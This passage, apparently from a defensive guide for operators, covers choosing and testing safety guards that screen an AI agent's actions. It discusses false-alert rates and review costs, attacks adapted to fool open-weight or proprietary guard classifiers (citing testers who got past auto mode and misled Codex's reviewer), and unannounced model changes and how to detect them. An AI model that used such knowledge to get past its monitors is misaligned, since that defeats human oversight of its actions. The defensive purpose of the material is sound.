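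Most alerts on live traffic will be false because dangerous actions are rare. The best guard in *StepShield* (2026) catches 95.4% of dangerous cases and flags 5.6% of harmless ones. About 60% of its alerts on the paper's test set are correct. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, as in the cost example, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

Reviewing the alerts can cost more than running the guards. In the example, A would block about 480 of the 100,000 actions and B about 870. At a minute each, reviewing these blocks would take up to 23 hours. That would cost up to about $2,300 at $100 an hour, compared with $440 for the calls to both guards. The operator can save time by reviewing only a random sample of the disagreements on low-risk actions.

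A silent run can't show how the agent reacts to the new guard's blocks, because the system ignores them. The operator should therefore switch first for actions that are easy to undo, such as edits to version-controlled files outside the project folder, and keep the old guard for payments and deletions. The operator can switch the other types of action as the evidence for each one grows.

Before switching, the operator should write down the conditions for going back to the old guard. If guard B's false-positive rate is really 0.8%, it will wrongly block about 8 of 1,000 harmless actions. Blocking 20 or more would be very unlikely at that rate, so it could be one condition for going back. One confirmed miss of a serious action may also be reason enough. Going back is only possible if the old guard's prompt, settings and model are still available, so the operator should check when the provider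 plans to retire that model.

### Attacks on a guard whose weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight guard and test attacks on their own machine until some get through, without the operator seeing the attempts. The provider of a proprietary model can log suspicious requests and close accounts, so public weights give an attacker an advantage.

Keeping a guard's weights secret gives little protection. Apollo Research's testers found attacks that got past auto mode, although its classifier runs on a model with secret weights, and OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer in Codex. Attackers can also learn from what a guard blocks. An operator who rejects open-weight guards only because their weights are public would still have to plan for attacks adapted to the proprietary guard.

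The test should therefore include attacks built to fool the new guard itself, because existing attacks may have been tuned to a different system. For example, the attacks in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent's model, so auto mode's perfect result there is little evidence of how it would handle attacks built to fool its classifier.

If adapted attacks succeed much more often than ordinary ones, the operator can retrain the guard on some of them and test it on the rest. Limits in code, such as a maximum payment or a fixed list of recipients, still hold when an attacker fools the model. Keeping the threshold and any retrained weights private may slow an attacker, but the operator should assume during testing that the attacker knows them.

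### Models that change without notice

A provider may later change the model behind a name, so an operator's test results may no longer apply. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can fix to one version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in use is the one that was evaluated for safety. Six of the nine have terms that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, so an operator should read the terms before publishing a comparison.

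Even a dated version may behave differently from week to week. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) studies cases where the provider considers the model unchanged but its configuration differs from the one that was tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a drop in Claude's quality in August and September 2025 to infrastructure bugs. The product around a model can change too. Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 led to six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

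Open weights prevent unannounced changes only if the operator runs the model or can verify what the host runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely unannounced changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The method needs log-probabilities, which hosts provide more often for open-weight models, so this doesn't show that proprietary models change less often. A host can compress an open-weight model or change the software that runs it without telling customers. An operator who runs the model from stored weights on a fixed software version decides when the guard changes.

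Checking a model for changes every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, using a method from Chauvin and colleagues. They send a one-letter prompt and compare the log-probabilities of the first output token over time. Only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log-probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two answers, so that even a small change in the model alters how often it gives each one.

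Neither method shows whether the guard has become better or worse, so the operator also needs a fixed set of test cases. Running a set of 235 dangerous and 1,000 harmless actions once would cost about $5 on guard A and 50 cents on guard B. The operator can run it every week and after any announced update or detected change, and compare each verdict with the one from the previous round. A guard that improves overall can still miss attacks it used to catch, as Anthropic's stronger auto mode did with about 2% of them. The operator should keep the test cases out of prompt tuning and training, and add new ones when the agent gets new tools.
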